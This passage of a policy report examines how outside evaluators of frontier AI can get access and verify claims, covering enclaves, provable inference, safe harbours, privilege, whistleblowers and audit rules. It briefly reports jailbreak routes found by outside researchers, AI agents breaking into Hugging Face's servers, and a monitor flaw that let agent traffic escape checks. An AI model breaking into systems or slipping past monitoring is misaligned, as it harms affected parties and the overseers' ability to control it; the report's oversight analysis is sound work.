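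An enclave also protects only what is inside it, and only if its operators set it up properly. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches that became known in November 2026 at companies that sell enclave-based access to AI models. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but the software inside the enclave accepted administrative commands without a password. An attacker used a second bug to reach that software and run malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had flagged the missing password in August but had not noticed the steps that made it dangerous. Before sending its questions, an evaluator would need to check both the attestation and the quality of the code it covers.

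Cryptography could in principle do the same job without a special chip. In secure multi-party computation, several computers share a calculation without seeing one another's inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) combined this with a check that the model had run correctly. The method was about 15 times as fast as the best cryptographic proofs at the time, but its guarantees were weaker and the model had only seven billion parameters.

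### Is the tested model the one people use?

Even a careful evaluator can end up testing a different model from the one the developer sells. Bucknall and colleagues note that the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit, so a developer has a reason to give evaluators a different version.

Britain ran into this problem with telecoms equipment. In 2010, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff, paid by Huawei and overseen by British intelligence, examined its source code. They found serious flaws in how Huawei wrote software, but for years they couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't give repeatable results. In 2019, the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that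 Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

AI evaluators have one advantage over Huawei's reviewers because a model's weights are a fixed file, which has a short computed fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if any weight changes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs safety benchmarks in an enclave and ties each result to the hash of the model that produced it. In its experiments, a model compressed to four bits per parameter did slightly worse on the benchmarks. If a developer had the full version evaluated but sold a compressed one because it is cheaper to run, the two hashes would differ.

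The hash shows which model the evaluator tested, but someone still has to show that the public gets the same one. A developer could do this by also serving its customers from enclaves and publishing attestations. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing enclave-based service. Otherwise, the evaluator needs evidence that comes with the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging which model is answering from its output alone is unreliable.

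FlashProve is a prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to a model's reply. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. After the model replies, a GPU computes a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning anything about the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof of this model's output took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast, though the earlier team may have used different hardware.

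Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. One H100 could produce the proofs for the evaluator's 300 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, in about 45 minutes.

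Proving every reply to every customer would be far too expensive, since it would take about 70 times as many chips as running the model, but an auditor needs only a sample. FlashProve creates its proofs after the fact, so the developer could record its replies and let the auditor choose at random which ones to prove. If a different model had written one reply in ten, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those replies, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it. The 44 proofs would take one H100 about seven minutes. If the different model had written only one reply in 100, the auditor would need about 460 checks for the same chance, which would take a little over an hour.

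The sample has to include replies sent to ordinary customers. If the auditor checked only the replies to its own queries, the developer could recognise the auditor's account and send only those queries to the right model.

FlashProve has limits that matter for frontier models. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that each request can have at most 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length before it answers, or works on a task for hours, uses far more. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover filters and other software around the model, so a developer could weaken its filters after the evaluation without changing the commitment. And the developer must process the prompts to create the proofs, so FlashProve doesn't keep the evaluator's questions secret.

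The code itself needs checking. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress," and there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

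Developers may still have a reason unrelated to audits to pay for verifiable inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that it would help a company detect insiders or attackers who tamper with its models after release.

### Documents and people

Hardware and cryptography protect files much better than they protect what a person has read. A program in an enclave could check whether any of the 300 questions appeared in the training data without showing the data to anyone. Bucknall and colleagues accept that such queries can find a known item, but think they are probably not enough for an open-ended search for harmful material. A person has to read internal test reports and interview staff, and will remember what they reveal about how the developer trains its models. To protect that information, developers have to rely on contracts, background checks and the evaluator's discretion.

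A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would give up some control over the evaluation, and the intermediary would become another target for thieves. A government institute with strong security might be able to act as the intermediary, at least for a developer that trusts that government.

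Mandatory evaluation would also change each side's bargaining position. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can walk away, so its secrets usually get better protection than the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and seriously compromise the security of models. That could happen if a law entitled every auditor to its own copy of the weights, which none of the tests in the worked case would need.

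## Can legal protection make it safer to share information?

Secure hardware can stop an evaluator from copying a model, but only the law can reduce the risk that a court will order a developer to produce a memo the evaluator has read. People use "safe harbour" to mean several kinds of legal protection, which help different people. A researcher safe harbour protects good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and account bans. Disclosure protection limits how regulators and plaintiffs can use what a developer has told an evaluator. Whistleblower rules protect employees who report dangers.

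US law currently offers little protection to the people involved in private evaluations. A developer that shows an evaluator its lawyers' advice may lose the right to keep that advice from plaintiffs, and California's whistleblower rules for frontier AI don't cover an employee who warns an evaluator. Broader protection might make companies more open, but it could also make them less careful and leave victims without evidence.

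### Evaluators without an invitation

Unlike METR and Apollo Research, many researchers have no agreement with a developer and test released models through ordinary accounts without asking permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders have found, including ways to get past a model's refusals by prompting it in less common languages and to remove its safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service.

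The leading developers' terms of service nonetheless prohibited testing for most sensitive flaws. A developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, so if the evaluator with the pathogen question sent its 300 questions from an ordinary account, it would look like someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer might close the account, and the evaluator would lose access for all its other work. Companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, lost access to the image generator Midjourney while testing whether it would reproduce film stills.

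Researchers also fear legal action. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, so breaking a website's terms of service is less likely to be a crime. But someone who opens a new account after a ban still takes a legal risk. Copyright law also forbids people to bypass technical locks on software. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over accounts rather than from the copyright rule. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

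Longpre and colleagues therefore asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a developer could let universities or nonprofits vouch for genuine researchers, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

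The evidence that research suffers without these promises is mostly anecdotal and comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described people who chose harmless topics over important ones, or shared sensitive findings only with friends. They also had a strong impression that researchers who knew OpenAI employees found it easier to join the company's access programmes. Nobody has measured how much research the lack of these promises has prevented.

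Companies have adopted parts of the idea. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited testers to break its models' safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its biology safeguards. But OpenAI's testers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the company still controlled who tested and what they published. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

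The EU's code of practice goes further by having signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a released model and publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, this promise comes with the access that signatories must give some evaluators after release, so it may not help a researcher who never applied for that access.

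Evaluators who probe models probably still risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists both risks, though it relies on Longpre and colleagues for this. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues also count an evaluator as fully independent only if it can continue its work from one model to the next. A safe harbour doesn't guarantee that, because a developer could keep its promise and still stop supplying free credits.

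A safe harbour also does not oblige a developer to give evaluators deeper access. The evaluator with the pathogen question would keep its account, but it would still face the model's refusals and filters, and it would have no access to activations or internal test results. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to released models, so it would not help anyone test a model before launch. A researcher safe harbour does make black-box testing safer and lets more people do it, which helps find common flaws.

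### When sharing a document gives up its privilege

A developer that voluntarily shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider usually waives legal privilege, and can't then withhold the same document from a plaintiff. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not claim privilege over legal bills and minutes that the tax authorities had asked for, because it had already given those documents to a Defense Department audit agency. In 2012, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refused to make an exception for documents shared with the government, even under a confidentiality agreement.

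Suppose a developer asks its lawyers whether it could be liable if its model helped someone make a pathogen. If the developer shares their advice with an evaluator, a person injured years later might also be able to read it.

Unlike a lawyer's memo, transcripts of the developer's biology tests are engineering records and probably not privileged, so a plaintiff could demand them whether or not an evaluator had seen them. Sharing them still adds some risk, because the plaintiff might learn from the evaluator's report what to ask for. But the concern about waiving privilege, which is a good reason to withhold the memo, hardly applies to the transcripts, and an evaluator needs those far more.

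Courts are more lenient about sharing documents that a company prepared for expected litigation. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided that Dow Chemical had not lost protection for such material by sharing it with its auditor, Deloitte. The court reasoned that Deloitte was not a likely opponent of Dow and had a professional duty to keep the material confidential. That reasoning might not cover an AI evaluator that exists largely to publish findings. The case for protection would be even weaker with a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, because the verifier would have to report to the government, which could take the developer to court.

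In 2006, Congress allowed a bank to give privileged information to a supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). The supervisor can use the information, and the bank's customers are no worse off, because the provision protects only information they already had no right to see.

The banking provision covers only government authorities, so it wouldn't apply to METR even if METR examined a bank. A developer and an evaluator can't create the same protection by contract, because their contract doesn't bind a future plaintiff. In the 2000s, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence considered a general version for disclosures to federal agencies, but dropped it. Congress could still pass one specifically for AI, and it would be easiest to write for a public body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

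Medicine offers a precedent for protecting information shared with private evaluators. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals report mistakes to "patient safety organizations," which can be private but must register with the federal health department. Reports that hospitals prepare for them are privileged, but patients' medical records are not, so an injured patient can still prove what happened. There have been disputes over which documents the privilege covers. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital use the Act to withhold incident reports that patients had a right to see under the state's constitution.

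Congress could give a similar privilege to the verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license. Limiting the privilege to licensed verifiers would matter, because otherwise a developer could call any friendly consultant an evaluator and shield embarrassing documents by sending them to it. The law would also have to address what verifiers publish, which is rarely an issue for patient safety organisations. It could let plaintiffs use anything a verifier publishes while protecting the notes and explanations that the developer wrote for the verifier.

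Some information is sensitive because it may reveal that the developer broke the law. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may keep training data private to defend themselves against copyright claims or accusations of mishandling data. An evaluator who searched the data for virology papers might come across pirated books. If the privilege covered the dataset itself, the developer could hide the evidence from the books' authors by showing the dataset to an evaluator. Even with disclosure protection, European data protection law may restrict the transfer of personal data to an evaluator.

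### Did protection make polluters more open?

American states have tried disclosure protection on a large scale. In 1993, Oregon gave companies a privilege for voluntary audits of their own compliance with environmental law. A company lost the privilege if it found a violation and didn't promptly start to fix it. More than 20 states followed with a privilege, immunity from penalties for violations that companies found and reported themselves, or both. Supporters expected companies to look harder for problems if the results couldn't hurt them.

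The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege laws because they could let companies hide evidence of pollution, and it offered lower fines instead. Under its policy, a company that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it quickly can avoid the punitive part of a fine. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm.

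The studies disagree about how much these protections achieved. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear difference in how much companies audited in states with and without such laws. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) used records of violations that companies had reported under the EPA's policy. It found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if state law gave them immunity for what they reported, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action.

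These results are compatible because the survey asked about auditing, while Short and Toffel studied reporting. A company may report more of what it finds without auditing more. Immunity also protects companies more than a privilege does, because it removes the penalty instead of keeping one document confidential. In a 2011 follow-up, Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their own violations later improved their compliance, which is evidence against the fear that leniency makes companies careless.

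None of this evidence measures what companies kept hidden, and states didn't adopt the laws at random. The comparison with AI is also loose. A factory operator knows when the factory has exceeded a legal limit and can report that violation. An AI developer decides whether to let an evaluator look for problems that neither has found yet. Most of those problems would break no specific rule, so immunity for reported violations would give the developer little reason to open its model to evaluators.

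### How broad should a shield be?

A developer might value protection from lawsuits over harm much more than protection for its documents. Under a 2025 draft of California's SB 813, a developer whose model had been certified by an approved private body would have had an affirmative defence (one the defendant has to prove) against claims for injury or property damage caused by the model. The legislature removed this defence before the bill became law in 2026, so under the law a recognised audit is only relevant evidence.

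The draft would have rewarded developers for passing an evaluation, however little they had shown the evaluator. People injured by a certified model might have received no compensation, even if a deeper test would have caught the flaw.

The main objection to legal protection for developers is that the threat of paying damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm, and the damages help the people it has hurt. A law that weakens this threat may lead a company to answer evaluators more honestly but also to take fewer precautions.

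The breadth of the protection matters because, in the illustrative model of the developer's choice, even complete protection for what the developer shares doesn't lead it to choose white-box access. The developer is 17 better off with black-box access than with white-box access, partly because it loses 100 if the evaluator finds a serious flaw. If all of that loss came from lawsuits over what the evaluator found, and a law removed it, the developer would still be 9 better off with black-box access, because a finding would still stop the sale and white-box access would still cost more.

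Now suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer also loses 150 whenever the evaluator misses a flaw that later hurts someone. With no legal protection, the developer prefers black-box access by 5. If the law protects only what the developer shares with the evaluator, the developer prefers white-box access by 3, because it wants to catch the flaw before release. If the law also shields the developer from most liability for later harm, cutting that loss from 150 to 50, it prefers black-box access by 5 again, because it has lost its main reason to look for the flaw. A law that protected disclosure but left liability for harm unchanged would avoid this problem.

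Existing and proposed rules differ in how much they take from victims:

| Design | What it protects | What an injured person could still use |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver, as in bank supervision | Documents that were already privileged | Everything they could have used before |
| Reporting privilege, as in patient safety | Reports prepared for a registered body | Original records and testimony about the facts |
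| Lower fines, as under the EPA's policy | The company, from part of a government penalty | Everything, including what the company reported |
| Audit privilege, as in some state environmental laws | The company's audit report | Evidence from other sources |
| Defence to liability, as in the 2025 draft of SB 813 | The company, from claims over a certified model | The evidence, but the claim might fail anyway |

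A privilege for reports or audits hurts victims only if the company would have written the document anyway. If a developer writes a frank assessment of its biology safeguards only because the law protects it, a plaintiff loses nothing, since the assessment would not otherwise exist. If the developer would have written it regardless, the privilege takes away what may be the plaintiff's best evidence. A law could reduce that loss by protecting only what a developer writes in reply to an evaluator's questions and leaving its routine test results available to courts.

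Pilots have a scheme that makes it safer to report their own mistakes. They send the reports to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration may not use them to punish the pilots unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of the same mistake from another source, it can still find a violation, though it will usually waive the penalty if the pilot reported promptly and the mistake was inadvertent. AI developers might respond less to similar protection, because a pilot may fear losing a licence more than a large company fears a fine.

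### Employees who speak to evaluators

Even a developer that wants to be open can share only what its managers know and choose to pass on, and employees may know more. In a letter of 29 October 2026, 20 House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The warnings came months before OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. An evaluator could not discover such a warning by testing the model.

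Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who go to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Private evaluators are not among the listed recipients. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A 2016 federal law similarly protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not those who reveal them to an evaluator.

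The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects reports made inside the company or to the authorities, and public disclosure in some circumstances. A private conversation with an evaluator such as Apollo Research doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, which showed how much this gap could matter. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine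 Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

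The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to the researchers' joint letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

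*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which relays a later Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to a different outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The investigation reportedly began after a news article in September about a design that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI had some reason to worry about spying, since police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

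The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. If the researchers leaked model designs, few people would want a whistleblower law to protect them. If Korbak's account is right, he lost his job over work that the evaluation depended on. Either way, the remaining staff can't tell from OpenAI's explanation what they may safely say to an evaluator, so the cautious response is to say less.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, or to give external auditors "much more limited access and scope." OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it announced a new agreement with METR. It is hard to check whether auditors' access and scope have become more limited. OpenAI has since promised evaluators conversations with its staff, but outsiders can't know how freely those staff speak.

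A narrow fix would extend legal protection to employees who share information with evaluators that have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The developer would lose little secrecy, because these evaluators would already have a duty to protect what they learn. The rule would cover an employee in Korbak's position who answered METR's questions, but not someone who sent model designs to a researcher with no such agreement.

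The evaluator could also run a channel that records each conversation and stores the record where managers can't read it. The disappearing messages made it harder for OpenAI to find out what the researchers had said and for the researchers to show that they had leaked nothing. A court or an arbitrator could use the record to check what was said.

The evaluator's own contract can undermine this protection. If OpenAI must attest to an employee's statement before Apollo Research can publish it, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what the employee said. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI could probably guess who had spoken.

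## What rules would make withholding costly?

Disclosure protection makes it less risky for a developer to share information. Lawmakers can also make withholding it harder or riskier. They could set a minimum level of access, require evaluators to report what a developer refused them, punish refusals, or stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Financial auditing and drug inspection have used some of these rules for years. A determined developer could comply with almost any one of these rules on paper only, and many of the ways to do so are easy to predict.

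### Access floors

An access floor is a minimum level of access that a rule requires the developer to give evaluators. It changes the developer's incentives by ruling out easy ways to comply, such as letting evaluators prompt the model for a week, but the minimum is hard to define.

The simplest minimum requirement is a fixed list of what the developer must provide. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the list might include the helpful-only version of the model, permission to fine-tune it, token probabilities, full transcripts of the developer's own tests, and 20 business days for testing. Both sides would know what is required, and a court could tell whether the developer had provided it. But a developer could supply every item in its least useful form. It could offer fine-tuning through a service whose filters reject biology data, hand over 50,000 pages of transcripts without an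 index, or start the 20-day clock before the evaluator's accounts work. A good list would therefore also specify how each item must be provided, such as by requiring that evaluators can fine-tune on any data they choose and get results within a day.

A regulator could instead set the minimum access according to risk, with deeper access required for more dangerous models. This would save evaluators' time for the models that matter most. However, the developer usually knows most about the risk and is the first to assess it. If a "high risk" rating triggers deeper access, the developer has a reason to run weaker tests and report a lower rating. The trigger should therefore be something outsiders can check, such as the amount of computation used in training or the model's score on a test that someone else runs.

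*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This avoids the need for a complete list of what to share. If the company builds a better tool for reading activations, for example, its evaluators get that too. The paper also recommends that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tell the evaluator that reason.

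A list might miss something important. In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A legislator drafting a list would be very unlikely to think of including the code that classifies the traffic.

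Developers may object that an evaluator could take what it learns to a rival. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that contracts can bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time, while many employees can move to one directly. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee.

Parity also has loopholes. A developer could choose a junior employee as the comparison, or restrict what its own risk team can see, though that would damage its safety work. And an evaluator with the same permissions as an employee may not know which internal records matter or whom to ask about them. A parity rule should therefore name a senior employee as the comparison and let evaluators question staff. The most workable minimum is probably a short, fixed list of requirements that apply in every case, with parity for everything else.

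### Reporting what the developer refused

Financial auditors have a standard way to deal with missing evidence. Their report gives one of four opinions, which an AI evaluator could adapt. The example in the last column is a developer's claim that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen.

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | What an AI evaluator could write |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and the accounts are fair | "The evidence supports the claim" |
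| Qualified for scope | Evidence is missing on a matter that could be important but is contained | "The evidence supports the claim, except that we could not test the model's new laboratory tools" |
| Disclaimer | The missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole | "We cannot say whether the claim is true" |
| Adverse | The evidence is sufficient and the accounts are seriously misleading | "The claim is false" |

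US auditing standards distinguish evidence that nobody could get from evidence that the client withheld. If the client imposed a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally doesn't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it for lack of evidence. A listed company that withholds an important document from its auditor therefore risks being delisted.

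AI evaluators have the beginnings of such a system. Apollo Research may explain how OpenAI's redactions, or its refusal to attest to what an employee said, limit Apollo's conclusions. But OpenAI can release its models regardless of what Apollo writes. For developers to lose something by refusing, a rule would have to attach a consequence to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, or customers would have to care whether a developer received one.

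A rule requiring evaluators to report scope limitations would also have to bind every evaluator. In the EU's platform audits, TikTok did worse than its competitors, apparently because its auditor was more willing to admit what it couldn't verify. If only scrupulous evaluators report them, developers will hire the others.

To be useful, a scope limitation should list what the evaluator asked for, what the developer refused and why, and which conclusions are weaker as a result. Boilerplate would comply in form only. If every report contains the same paragraph about limited time and imperfect methods, readers will learn to skip it.

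### Grading the confidence of a conclusion

Most customers won't read such a list, but more of them might read a grade. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which tie confidence in an audit's conclusions to the evidence behind them. (These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.) At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company.

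AAL-1 matched the best practice in AI when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet do an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, because the technical methods and the organisations to carry them out don't exist.

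The levels could give developers a reason to grant deep access by distinguishing those that passed a deep audit from those that passed a shallow one. An insurer could charge developers less after an AAL-2 audit, or a government could buy only from developers that have had one. In the illustrative model, a developer does better by granting white-box access if the value of passing a black-box audit falls from 50 to below about 32. It is unknown whether buyers would value a shallow audit that much less, and a developer with no serious competitor might not care if they did.

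A developer could still advertise an "independent audit" and leave the assurance level in an appendix, so a rule would have to require the company to state the level wherever it mentions the result. An old level can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Otherwise, a developer could earn AAL-2 in January, replace the model in March and keep using the level.

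### Penalties for refusing and for misleading

The harshest rule treats refused access as a failed test. US drug law has done this since 2012. If a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in, the law deems the drugs made there "adulterated," and selling them is illegal even if inspectors have found nothing wrong with them. Similarly, in sport, an athlete who refuses to give a sample can face the same ban as one who tests positive.

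Applied to AI, such a rule would remove the advantage of hiding a flaw, because the developer would lose permission to sell the model either way. But the rule works only if failing has consequences, so it would achieve little in Illinois, where developers can release a model without passing an audit. A developer that expects to fail might also keep the model for internal use, where it could still do harm, so the rule would have to cover internal use as well as sales.

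Some refusals are reasonable. An evaluator might ask for customers' private conversations, or want to copy the weights to its own computer. If every refusal counted as a failure, evaluators would have too much power over developers, and careless evaluators could create security risks. A technical arbitrator could decide within a few days whether a request was necessary and whether a safer alternative would do. A developer could still stall without refusing, which is presumably why the drug law covers delay as well as denial.

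Fines for obstruction are easier to adjust, and regulators already use them elsewhere. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on a room where they had stored documents overnight. The Commission didn't need to show what anyone had done with the documents.

A fine can also be too small to matter. In 2021 Britain's competition authority fined Facebook £50.5 million, roughly five hours of its revenue, mostly for deliberately failing to report required information during a merger investigation. In the illustrative model, the developer gains 17 by offering only black-box access, so if a regulator fined one refusal in five, the fine would have to exceed 85 to deter it. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU AI Act, scales better with company size than a fixed sum.

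A developer can avoid a fine for refusing access by granting it and then lying to the evaluator. Congress addressed this problem for financial audits in section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The section bars a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the company's accounts materially misleading. Under the SEC's rules, an attempt is a violation even if it fails. The SEC's examples of improper influence include threatening to cancel an auditor's contract if the auditor objects to the company's accounting.

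Section 303 penalizes individuals, who, like Boeing's pilots, may care little about a fine that the company will pay years later. A manager might think harder before falsely telling an evaluator that a test had never failed if the lie could bring a personal penalty. Section 303 covers deception that could distort a published financial statement, so an AI version would most naturally cover deception that could distort the developer's published safety claims.

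Financial auditors also require management to sign a statement that it has provided all relevant records, and they can't issue an unqualified opinion if management refuses. A senior executive at an AI developer could similarly sign a statement that the evaluator had received every internal test result relevant to a claim, including unfavourable ones. This would help evaluators get evidence they can't request because they don't know it exists.

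Rules against misleading an auditor could also make staff more guarded. If a careless answer might lead to a penalty, a company may route every question through its lawyers, and the evaluator will get replies that are accurate but slow and unhelpful. Section 303 limits this danger by targeting fraudulent conduct. An honest mistake that an employee corrects promptly should carry no penalty.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the evaluator

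A right to more access is less useful if the evaluator doesn't want to use it. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest under a combination of random assignment, central payment and checks on their work. AI has too few evaluators for random assignment to work well, but a regulator could approve a developer's choice of evaluator, or require the developer to choose from an accredited list. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't pick an evaluator because it asks for less.

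Evaluators differ in how they are paid. Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates, which never depend on the results, and it recuses staff with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. METR accepts free access to models but no payment. If developers paid a levy into a fund controlled by a regulator, evaluators' income would depend less on developers' goodwill. But developers would still control future access, job offers and other business.

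Dismissal has received less attention, even though a developer that can end an evaluation at any time can end it when the findings look bad. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention limiting a developer's legal and reputational risk with exit clauses that would let it withdraw before publication. Such clauses might persuade a company worried about those risks to volunteer, but in a mandatory evaluation they would let the developer cancel any report it disliked.

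Securities law offers a better model. A listed company may change its auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The former auditor must say in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

The most widely supported set of terms so far is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, and their organisations would benefit from some of the terms. The letter sets out five conditions:

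- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no owner or significant other business among frontier developers. Their pay should never depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
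- They should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- Their access should match that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The letter would let a developer request redactions to a published report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security or public safety. That would rule out redacting a finding because it is embarrassing. These limits might not have changed METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, though, because estimates of algorithmic progress are arguably intellectual property and the letter doesn't name anyone to settle disputes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want public reports at least every quarter, in which the evaluator says whether any redaction is material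 to its conclusions.

They also want serious concerns to go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to government if nobody acts. This gives evaluators somewhere to take findings they can't publish, and it makes it harder for senior people at the company to say later that they didn't know.

### AEF-1 and the limits of a checklist

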